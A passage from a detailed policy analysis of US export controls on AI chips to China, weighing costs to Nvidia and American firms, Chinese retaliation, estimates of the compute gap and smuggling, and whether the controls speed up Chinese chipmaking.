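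Nvidia's $400 million write-off of excess H200s also supports CSIS's argument, because the company probably would not have written them off if American customers had been waiting for them. Data centre operators with limited electricity and floor space would rather install newer chips. A finished H200 that no American customer wants is a lost sale, even if its memory could have gone into a better chip a few months earlier.

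The cost of a ban can also change over time. The supply of chips is roughly fixed for a few quarters, but Kress told investors that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade, according to Kerravala. If Nvidia could rely on Chinese demand for years, it would order more capacity, and its suppliers would build some of it. A ban that costs almost nothing in its first year could therefore cost a good deal by its fifth. Exports that at first left American buyers short of chips would also do so less once the factories had expanded.

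On this evidence, the ban on Nvidia's best chips has probably cost it little so far, because it could sell them to other buyers. The H20 ban was expensive because Nvidia had made that chip for China. H200 sales to China fall between these two cases. Selling unwanted stock brings in money without taking chips from American buyers, but a large new production run for China would probably divert some memory and factory time from newer chips.

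Makers of chipmaking equipment cannot replace Chinese customers as easily, because China is building so many factories. But US exports of this equipment to China fell only modestly, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator figures that CSIS cites. Chinese factories may have bought more of the older machines that the rules still allowed.

Foreign competitors appear to have gained. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), matched American controls on specific products to monthly trade figures. American chip exports fell in the short term, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. The trade figures are a poor guide to Nvidia's losses, because most of its chips are made in Taiwan and can be sold abroad without passing through the United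 States. The equipment figures support the complaint that American firms lose business to foreign competitors when allies don't impose the same controls. This is also an argument for getting allies to adopt the same controls, as the MATCH Act tries to do.

### Cheaper computing power at home

Some American companies may gain from the controls. If Chinese companies cannot bid for Nvidia's best chips, the price should be lower for everyone else.

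In the example of the 100 chips, suppose Chinese bids would raise the price from $25,000 to $26,000 per chip, and American buyers would give up ten chips as a result. Without a ban, Nvidia would earn $100,000 more, but $90,000 of it would come from the American companies buying the other 90. A ban therefore mainly moves money from Nvidia to its American customers. The United States as a whole loses only about $5,000, because China would have paid $260,000 for ten chips that the Americans who get them value at roughly $255,000.

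This makes Nvidia's revenue a bad measure of the national cost. It also explains why American cloud companies and AI developers might support a policy that Nvidia opposes, whatever they think about security.

Evidence on actual prices is limited. In *Are U.S. export controls an effective policy for innovation?*, Grzana used American consumer and import prices to study who pays for the semiconductor controls. She found that they lowered the price of electronics containing chips but raised the price of imported chips. Only the first result fits the argument. Neither result is much evidence about AI data centres, which buy hardware very different from phones and laptops.

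American companies may also keep AI and cloud business that would otherwise go to Chinese rivals. Suppose Alibaba bought 100,000 H200s for $2.5 billion. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, Nvidia would make about $1.9 billion before overheads. If Alibaba rented out each chip at $2 an hour for 70 per cent of the time, it would take in about $1.2 billion a year, or $4.9 billion over four years. Under these assumed rental terms, renting out the chips would bring in more revenue than selling them.

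The amount of that $4.9 billion the controls would protect again depends on supply. If the chips were scarce and American cloud companies installed them instead, the whole amount could go to American firms, and Nvidia would lose nothing. If nobody else wanted the chips, American cloud companies would gain only the customers that Alibaba could no longer serve. Most of those customers are in China, where they do little business. If they captured a fifth of the revenue, they would receive about $1 billion. They would still have to pay for electricity, buildings and chips out of that, so it would not make up for Nvidia's lost profit.

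The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres also threatens cloud revenue from renting computing power to Chinese developers. Some of that revenue went to American firms or to foreign firms that buy from Nvidia.

### The cost of Chinese retaliation

Beijing's retaliation spreads the cost to companies that have never sold a chip to China. Micron, which did sell chips there, was an early target. China barred its memory chips from certain infrastructure in May 2023, and CSIS writes that this likely contributed to a 49 per cent fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. The ban's contribution must have been small, because the financial year ended in August and the whole memory industry was in a slump. The lasting damage may be greater, since ITIF reports that Micron plans to stop supplying server chips to China.

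China then announced export controls on raw materials, starting with gallium and germanium in July 2023. It produces about 90 per cent of the world's gallium and about 60 per cent of its germanium. It added graphite in October 2023, the same month BIS tightened the chip rules.

China's licensing of rare earth exports did much more harm. Since April 2025 Beijing has required licences to export seven rare earth elements and magnets made from them. Carmakers use the magnets in motors, and that May a shortage forced Ford to close a factory in Chicago for a week. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* points out that the licences applied to exports to every country. The Trump administration responded by restricting exports of chip-design software and ethane, a raw material for plastics, and by suspending export licences for machine tools and aviation equipment. American sellers of those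 products lost business because of a dispute that had begun over other goods.

It is hard to say how much of this to blame on the chip controls, since President Trump's tariffs were at least part of the cause. The link to the controls is clearer in the autumn of 2025. At the end of September, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which would have closed the subsidiary loophole that McGuire had complained about. Ten days later, Beijing announced much broader controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met at the end of October, and each government suspended its new rule for a year.

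American manufacturers avoided a serious shortage, but the United States gave up, at least for a time, a rule that its own officials had thought necessary for security. No one's accounts record that concession as a lost sale. China could make a similar threat whenever the United States tries to tighten the chip controls, for as long as American factories depend on Chinese magnets.

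## How much computing power the controls deny China

The controls improve American security only if they leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have and this makes its AI models weaker or scarcer. Analysts can estimate the amount of compute reasonably well because very few companies design AI chips. In late 2025, chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of global AI computing capacity, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. It is much harder to know what Chinese developers would have built with more chips.

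### How IFP estimated the American advantage

The most detailed estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). In December 2025, as the Trump administration was deciding whether to allow H200 sales to China, IFP calculated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. With unlimited H200 sales, the ratio would fall to single digits. These ratios exclude chips made in earlier years.

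The calculation builds on an earlier paper, IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), which converted every chip into equivalents of the B300, Nvidia's best Blackwell chip. IFP estimated Nvidia's output from the company's revenue and expected growth, then scaled it up to include other American designers, which gave 6.89 million B300s for 2026. For China, it averaged two forecasts of Huawei's output, 62,000 and 160,000, and added 50% for other Chinese designers, which gave 167,000. IFP assumed that American buyers would take three-quarters of the American-designed chips and other countries the rest. American buyers would then get 5.17 million B300s, about 31 times China's output.

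The December paper replaced this single figure with a range because the result depends on the number format, which is how many bits a chip uses to store each number. Calculations with fewer bits are faster but less accurate. Blackwells can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while H200s and Huawei's chips need at least 8 bits.

The earlier ratio of 31 to 1 used BIS's performance score, which gives a B300 60,000 points at 4 bits but 40,000 at 8 bits. If developers stick to 8 bits, each B300 counts for a third less relative to a Huawei chip, and the advantage drops to 21 to 1. If they use 4 bits wherever they can, a B300 performs three times as many operations a second as it does at 8 bits. IFP thought about 70 per cent of American compute could benefit, which multiplies the American 8-bit total by 2.4 and raises the advantage to about 49 to 1.

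| US advantage in compute produced in 2026 | At 8 bits | With 4-bit calculation |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 21 | 49 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, mildest scenario | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| Unlimited H200 sales, most extreme scenario | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The paper's summary gives the range with unlimited sales as 6.7 to 1.2, which combines the two columns, though the body gives the lower figure as 1.3. The body also describes the 8-bit results as assuming widespread 4-bit use, which must be a slip, since the next sentence introduces 4-bit use as the alternative. When IFP published the paper, it knew of no developer that had trained a model using the Blackwell's extra 4-bit speed, so the 8-bit column was the better guide to training at the time.

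### The assumptions that matter most

When exports are allowed, Chinese demand has the largest effect on the results. In the mildest scenario, China buys the equivalent of 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned production, matching its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. A middle scenario uses 45 per cent, based on how heavily China stockpiled chipmaking equipment in 2024. In the most extreme scenario, every American chip designer sells to China, including companies such as Google that normally only rent out their chips. The October paper, which considered sales of a reduced Blackwell, put the American advantage in these three scenarios at 4.0, 2.4 and 1.6 to 1.

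IFP estimated that an H200 training cluster provides about 70 per cent as much 8-bit performance per dollar as a B300 cluster, so a Chinese developer could match an American cluster by paying about 50 per cent more. For many inference tasks, the two chips cost about the same to use. The number of chips China can buy therefore matters more than whether it gets the latest ones.

The supply assumption matters less. If chips for China come out of other buyers' orders, the October paper's mildest result falls from 4.0 to 3.3 and its middle result from 2.4 to 1.7. In the most extreme scenario, China ends up slightly ahead.

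The $15 billion in Chinese state subsidies that IFP allowed for would buy 600,000 H200s at $25,000 each. Together, those chips would have almost as much 8-bit computing power as all the chips IFP expected China to make in 2026. But IFP didn't expect the subsidy to cover the full extra cost of H200s in any of its scenarios.

The comparison between 21 and 4 exaggerates the effect of H200 sales, because only the scenarios with sales include smuggled Blackwells. In the October paper, IFP found that smuggling equal to 4 per cent of American production would reduce the American advantage under a complete ban from 31 to less than 12. The same amount of smuggling would reduce the 8-bit figure from 21 to about 10. Unlimited H200 sales would still more than halve the advantage, from about 10 to 4 or below.

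### What happened in 2026

IFP's forecast of Chinese demand was far too high. Its mildest scenario implies sales of about 2 million H200s in 2026. Judging by its reported revenue, Nvidia had sold about 130,000 by the end of October, less than a quarter of the number BIS had licensed by May. IFP had reasoned that Chinese companies would want the H200 because Beijing had not restricted it and no Chinese chip could match it, but Beijing then told them to pause their orders.

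The Carnegie Endowment (2025) came closer when it suggested that a big announcement might lead only to "a slow drip of exports", but it expected Washington to hold back supply. Chinese policy may have denied Chinese developers more H200 compute in 2026 than American policy did, though American controls still deny them Blackwell chips.

IFP's assumptions about production have held up better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. IFP's forecasts implied between 1 and 4 per cent. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much of it to use this year.

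Epoch AI also estimated from customs and production data that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That is an American advantage of about 7 to 1 in accumulated chips. It is lower than Phillips-Robins and Tan's estimate of between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, but much higher than the less than 2 to 1 implied by ITIF's figures.

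These ratios probably overstate China's computing power a little because they rely on manufacturers' stated performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, by that measure, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China, but warns that real performance may differ. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the stated processing power of Nvidia's H100, the H200's predecessor, but CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers concluded it performs only 60 per cent as well. China's data centres are also smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

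### Smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the central estimate, smuggled chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year.

More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the number smuggled at 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025. The 2025 chips were also more powerful, with Blackwells making up about half. Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's AI compute and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that the total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's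 AI compute would be smuggled.

The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI considered shares from 10% to 80%. The cases that prosecutors and journalists have described add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, though courts have not tested most of these allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled part of its method on the CNAS study. SemiAnalysis's estimate, equivalent to about a million chips, is compatible with Epoch AI's range.

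Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is 3 to 5 per cent of IFP's estimate of American production that year, depending on the number format, so IFP's assumption of 4 per cent was reasonable. The share may be lower in 2026 because the authorities have disrupted several large operations.

### Rented chips and the November rule

None of these smuggling estimates includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting them was generally legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted rented compute along with legal purchases, smuggled chips and domestic production. It estimated that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), out of a world total of about 20 million.

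Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that about 2 million were physically in China. The other 800,000 might be rented, but the two estimates use different methods, so the difference between them is only weak evidence of renting. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million were available to rent commercially. No public figure shows how many of these were used by Chinese companies.

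The rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls this way. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to align the treatment of remote access with the existing controls on shipping chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined performance score of 12 million, and BIS adds together data centres that operate as a single network.

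Twelve million points is about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, which is very little for a leading AI developer. Training the trillion-number model from the opening example on 760 H200s would take more than 12 years. A small company could still rent enough chips to run a model or adapt an existing one.

The rule also covers chips exported for one purpose and later used for another. In May, BIS guidance had let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing advanced chips until further notice (Holland & Knight, 2026). Centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold now have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

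This matters most to an operator that still needs new American chips, as does a threat to cut off sales to China. BIS considers the risk of diversion high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, so it has also introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going there, with an exception for American-owned companies.

Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, appears to depend heavily on overseas compute. It usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the interval to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses that compute entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Even if each new model came out as close to the American frontier as before, a 12-month interval would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, because its latest model would be six months old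 on average instead of three. The lag would grow further if the company also had to train smaller models.

This is a forecast from unnamed sources about a complete loss of access. BIS may grant some licences, and Moonshot could buy H200s if Beijing let it. Moonshot would also have reason to exaggerate if it wanted to persuade Beijing to allow those purchases.

### How much compute the controls take away

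These figures allow a rough estimate for 2026, measured in B300s at 8 bits. China's own production equals about 250,000, and the H200s it bought by October add another 50,000. Smuggling might add 190,000 if it continued at the 2025 level, or 280,000 on IFP's assumption. The total is 490,000 to 580,000, against 5.17 million for the United States, which gives the United States an advantage of 9 or 10 to 1 in the year's new chips. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would reduce that advantage.

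Without the chip controls, Chinese companies might have bought 26 per cent of Nvidia's output, as they did before 2022. That would have given them about 1.1 million B300s, or nearly 1.4 million including Chinese-made chips. On that basis, the controls have cut China's new compute by around 60 per cent.

The weak point in this estimate is again that Beijing might have limited purchases of Blackwells, as it did with H200s, though it might have found the best chips harder to turn down. The estimate also leaves out the additional chips China would probably make itself if there were no controls on chipmaking equipment.

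### How far behind Chinese models are

Analysts usually measure the gap between models by finding the American model that a new Chinese one matches and counting the months between their releases. Amodei used such a comparison to estimate that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind. Anthropic's estimate of the gap in May 2026 was "at least several months".

Two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, anyone can download it, and Moonshot said its performance approached that of Fable, Anthropic's leading model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". In October K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test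 of how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that this was close to the score of Claude Opus 5.5, another leading Anthropic model.

Estimates that put China only weeks behind probably understate the gap between the best models in existence, and so the effect of the controls, because they compare only models that the public can use. An American developer may have a stronger model for months before outsiders can test it. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and the US government forced the company to withdraw Fable and Mythos a month before K3 came out. A model can also match its rivals on one test and be well behind on others. "Several months" is a safer description than "weeks", but even that is a small gap for a country with a tenth of the new chips.

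Critics can also point to how Chinese developers have adapted. American Action Forum sees DeepSeek's success as a sign that technical ingenuity can offset a shortage of compute. It compares the chip controls to the Western restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc, which delayed technology transfer without preventing it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. If each processor did 60 per cent as much work as an H100, the cluster could train the example model in about four months, but Meituan would have had to keep the processors working together throughout. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips, according to IFP.

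### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

The shortage is easier to see in Chinese AI developers' services than in their test scores. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, customers paying 199 yuan a month complained that a few complex tasks used up most of their allowance. One developer found that the old 699-yuan plan had provided nearly twice as much use as the new one at the same price. Moonshot had turned down business customers as early as 2024 because it lacked compute. According to Huxiu, research and serving customers compete for the same chips. Chinese use of AI models nearly quadrupled between December 2025 and June 2026, to about 500 trillion tokens a day.

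A company might also reduce allowances to make more money, so the complaints alone do not prove a shortage. But Moonshot cut its per-token price for software developers by about a third at the same time, and other companies report the same problem. CNAS (2026) notes that Chinese AI companies call the lack of chips the critical bottleneck to their progress. In January, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) linked the leaders' caution to the compute gap with the United States.

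### Why a small model gap can coexist with a large compute gap

Training one excellent model takes a small part of a country's compute. The example model needs 40,000 H200s for three months, about 2 per cent of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. China's chips belong to many companies, so no single developer can use them all, but a few can each assemble enough for a competitive model. American developers' extra chips let them train more such models, run more experiments and serve more customers.

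A follower also needs less compute than a leader. Suppose the leader runs 30 experiments to find out how to build a better model, and each uses 5 per cent as much compute as the final training run. The experiments and the final run together use two and a half times as much compute as the final run alone. A follower who learns which method worked can skip the experiments and use only 40 per cent as much compute as the leader. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from American models' answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warns that their growing use of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could undercut the chip controls.

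Copying the leader's method saves the follower little when it runs the finished model, because it still needs chips for every customer and every agent. This is why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) could predict that China would match American models within the year and still see a lasting American advantage in total compute. Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) reports that, after K3 came out, analysts also expected demand for compute to keep rising.

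China's six leading AI companies bring in about a tenth as much revenue from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. This gap is only weak evidence that a lack of chips holds the Chinese companies back, because lower prices and a smaller market for business software in China may explain much of it.

The small gap in models therefore does not show that the controls have failed. With twice as many chips, Chinese developers might have caught up completely, or their models might be about as good as they are now. The next year should provide better evidence, because the US government is restricting overseas compute while American developers crack down on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* presents the combination as very serious for Chinese developers. But if their models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the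 delay came from the chip controls and how much from losing access to American models' answers.

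## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

For decades Beijing urged Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but most kept buying foreign ones, which were better. Critics argue that the controls have led Chinese companies to start switching. In the fullest version of this argument, CSIS says that a company that could lose its American supplier at any time has its own reason to look for a Chinese one. Its orders help that supplier improve its products, so more companies switch. They then have little reason to return if Washington later relaxes the rules. CSIS concludes that any advantage the United States has gained may not last.

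Chipmaking equipment is the clearest example. The Chinese government began its largest programme of support for the chip industry in 2014 and 2015, yet before the controls Chinese toolmakers had only about 10 to 15 per cent of their home market. Their share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

Extra effort in China makes the controls self-defeating only if the controls caused it and it produces enough good chips to replace the American ones that China has lost. Much of the evidence that critics cite is Chinese progress since 2022, which does not show how much progress China would have made without the controls.

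### The 2007 China rule

The best causal evidence comes from an older American rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how Chinese manufacturers reacted in June 2007, when BIS tightened its controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. American exporters then needed a licence for a listed product if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put it to military use in China. Many exporters could not tell how a buyer would use a product, so they stopped selling.

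BIS's draft rule covered 77 product codes. After public objections, BIS dropped 18 and kept 59, weighing mainly the goods' military value, but also how much American firms exported and whether China could buy the goods elsewhere. The researchers used data from 2000 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported goods under at least one of the 59 controlled codes before 2007 with firms that had imported goods under the dropped codes but none under the controlled ones. BIS had considered controlling both sets of goods, so the two groups were fairly similar, and a gap that opened between them after 2007 probably came from the rule.

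| Outcome for affected firms | Change relative to the other firms |
|---|---|
| Controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications in controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Patent applications in other technologies | +41.6% |
| Active inventors | +30.4% |

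The patent percentages are approximate. The researchers estimated each one separately, using a mathematical transformation of the patent counts, so the total can appear to grow by less than both of its parts, which is impossible in the actual counts. Private firms accounted for most of the increase, which grew over several years.

The researchers also looked at Chinese companies that supplied these firms with goods like the controlled ones. These suppliers' patent applications in related technologies rose by 361 per cent, but from a very low base. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, which implies a rise from about two applications a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. The researchers had to identify the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, so they may have included companies that became suppliers only because they had learned to make the controlled goods,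 which would exaggerate the effect.

The main finding, that affected firms patented more, is fairly solid. It held when the researchers paired each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and research record, though the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method gave similar but less precise estimates. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which suggests that firms were not just copying foreign inventions.

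In 2006 Beijing launched a long-term plan to promote home-grown technology, which may account for some of the increase if it favoured technologies with military value. The researchers allowed for differences between counties in each year, which would remove the effect of local subsidies but not of a national preference for those technologies.

### From the 2007 goods to AI chips

A company can patent many small improvements without matching the best foreign product. Liu and colleagues do not settle whether the extra inventions lasted or made firms much more productive. The affected firms' sales fell 3.4 per cent relative to the others, so innovation did not fully make up for the imports they lost.

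The goods controlled in 2007 were also easier to replace. Affected firms became 18 percentage points less likely to import controlled goods from the United States, but only 10 points less likely to import them at all, so some found other foreign suppliers. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has no comparable foreign supplier. The United States and its allies also withhold some of the machines a Chinese supplier would need to make a substitute. Chinese firms may have a stronger motive to innovate than they did in 2007, but substitutes are much harder to make.

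Liu and colleagues cite research showing that China's cuts to its own rare earth exports in 2010 encouraged new supply elsewhere and innovation in the industries that use these metals. Yet 15 years later, a shortage of Chinese magnets could still close a Ford factory. Export controls can therefore encourage a good deal of innovation without ending importers' dependence on the restricted goods.

### How many AI chips China makes

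Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, while Nvidia's output rises from 4.5 million to 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker. Its latest, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. After adjusting for performance, Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, against 23 million for Nvidia.

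Much of this output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Because high-bandwidth memory is so scarce, Epoch AI also estimates where Huawei will get the memory for its 2026 chips:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 |
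| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about a sixth of these chips would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and a third would have foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. The 950PR avoids the shortage by using slower memory, which limits it mainly to the first stage of inference, when a model reads the user's prompt.

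Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. By that year Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable memory and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, a gap of roughly 100 to 1. At that share, Huawei would make more compute than it does today only if Nvidia's output nearly quadrupled in the meantime. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites figures with the same trend, in which Chinese production capacity falls from 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2.2 per cent in 2027.

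The controls on chipmaking equipment hold back China's processors as well as its memory. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030. CSIS mentions reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built such a machine, partly from old ASML components, but a prototype is a long way from mass production. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, while TSMC takes about three months for similar chips.

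SMIC can still make a lot of processors. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's Ascend AI chips to need at most 20,000, so SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck for their production. But TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) warned that competition for SMIC's capacity could prevent Cambricon, a rival of Huawei, from tripling its output as planned.

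### A larger share of a restricted market

Chinese chipmakers' progress looks faster when measured by their share of the home market. According to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), the research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025. It predicted that in 2026 Nvidia's share would fall to 8 per cent and Huawei's would rise to 50 per cent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company had about 95 per cent before the controls.

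Part of this change comes from Nvidia selling less, which raises every other supplier's share. If Nvidia had sold nothing in 2026 and everyone else had sold as much as before, Huawei's share would have risen from 40 to 67 per cent. Bernstein's lower figure implies that it expects the remaining suppliers to grow faster than Huawei. Some of them are already large. CSIS reports that at least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or received orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and that Alibaba has delivered more than 100,000 of a chip it compares to Nvidia's H20.

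Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in autumn 2026 that the company's Ascend chips had probably overtaken Nvidia's in China but that supply fell far short of domestic demand, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). He gave no market share figure. The price of Huawei's 950PR chip rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because memory became more expensive. The 910C had sold out by August, as Liang reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (2026), yet domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

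These shortages weaken, at least for now, the argument that the controls defeat themselves by sending customers to Huawei. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. Blocking another H200 sale may let Huawei charge more and spend the extra profit on research, but it does not get Huawei any more memory. The controls on equipment also directly reduce what Chinese factories can make. In the short run, the controls as a whole probably lower China's output of AI chips.

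The effect on software may last longer. DeepSeek has released tools that let developers program Nvidia's and Huawei's chips in the same way, which makes it easier for other companies to switch. In August, Nvidia warned investors that its absence from Chinese data centres was helping competitors win customers and developers. But Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

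### What Beijing did when it could buy

Since July 2025, Washington has twice offered China chips it had banned. Beijing's response is some evidence of what it would do without the controls.

The first offer was the H20. The same month the Trump administration lifted its ban on selling the chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in it. Nvidia denied that the chip had backdoors, but Beijing told companies not to buy it.

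Beijing was more ambivalent about the H200. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that early in 2026 Beijing authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s and considered making buyers purchase a quota of Chinese chips with each order. The companies did not immediately place orders, and the US State Department was holding up export licences while it pressed for tighter conditions. By late February Nvidia had sold no H200s in China, and both governments were partly responsible.

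The United States then approved more buyers, but deliveries remained negligible in July, as Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese processors for inference where possible. In August, James reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Most of the chips that the two companies could buy under their American licences had to stay outside mainland China.

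AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that by early November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. That many chips would cost $15 billion at $25,000 each, but Nvidia had reported no more than about $3.3 billion of H200 sales to China in the two quarters to October. Nvidia may not yet have counted the stored chips as sold, or the sources may be wrong. Later in November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips.

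Chinese companies would clearly have bought more. At the end of October a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier and over $100,000 for each chip and its share of the server. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total at list price. If Beijing lets those cards in, they will bring Nvidia far more Chinese revenue than the H200 has.

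CSIS's argument assumes that fear of being cut off gives Chinese companies their own reason to choose Chinese suppliers. That may be true of chipmaking equipment, but companies still want to buy Nvidia's AI chips, and the Chinese government is holding them back.

### The Chinese argument over the H200

Wang and Delach studied what Chinese state newspapers and commentators close to policy wrote about the H200. Those in favour of buying it said the shortage of compute was slowing both the training and use of Chinese AI. The Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times noted that chips like the H100 and H200 were still better for heavy training work.

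Several of the objections to buying were responses to American policy. The H20 ban had come without warning and left companies vulnerable if they had built their systems around the chip. The state newspaper Economic Daily argued that temporarily relaxing the controls could not repair the trust such policy had destroyed. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof that its chips were secure.

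Beijing might have made other objections even if the United States had never restricted chip exports. One was that imported chips would take customers from Chinese chipmakers when they needed large orders and experience. Another was that developers would become tied to CUDA, as American advocates of chip sales hope. When Sacks and Huang say publicly that the sales will keep China dependent, they give Beijing a reason to refuse the chips.

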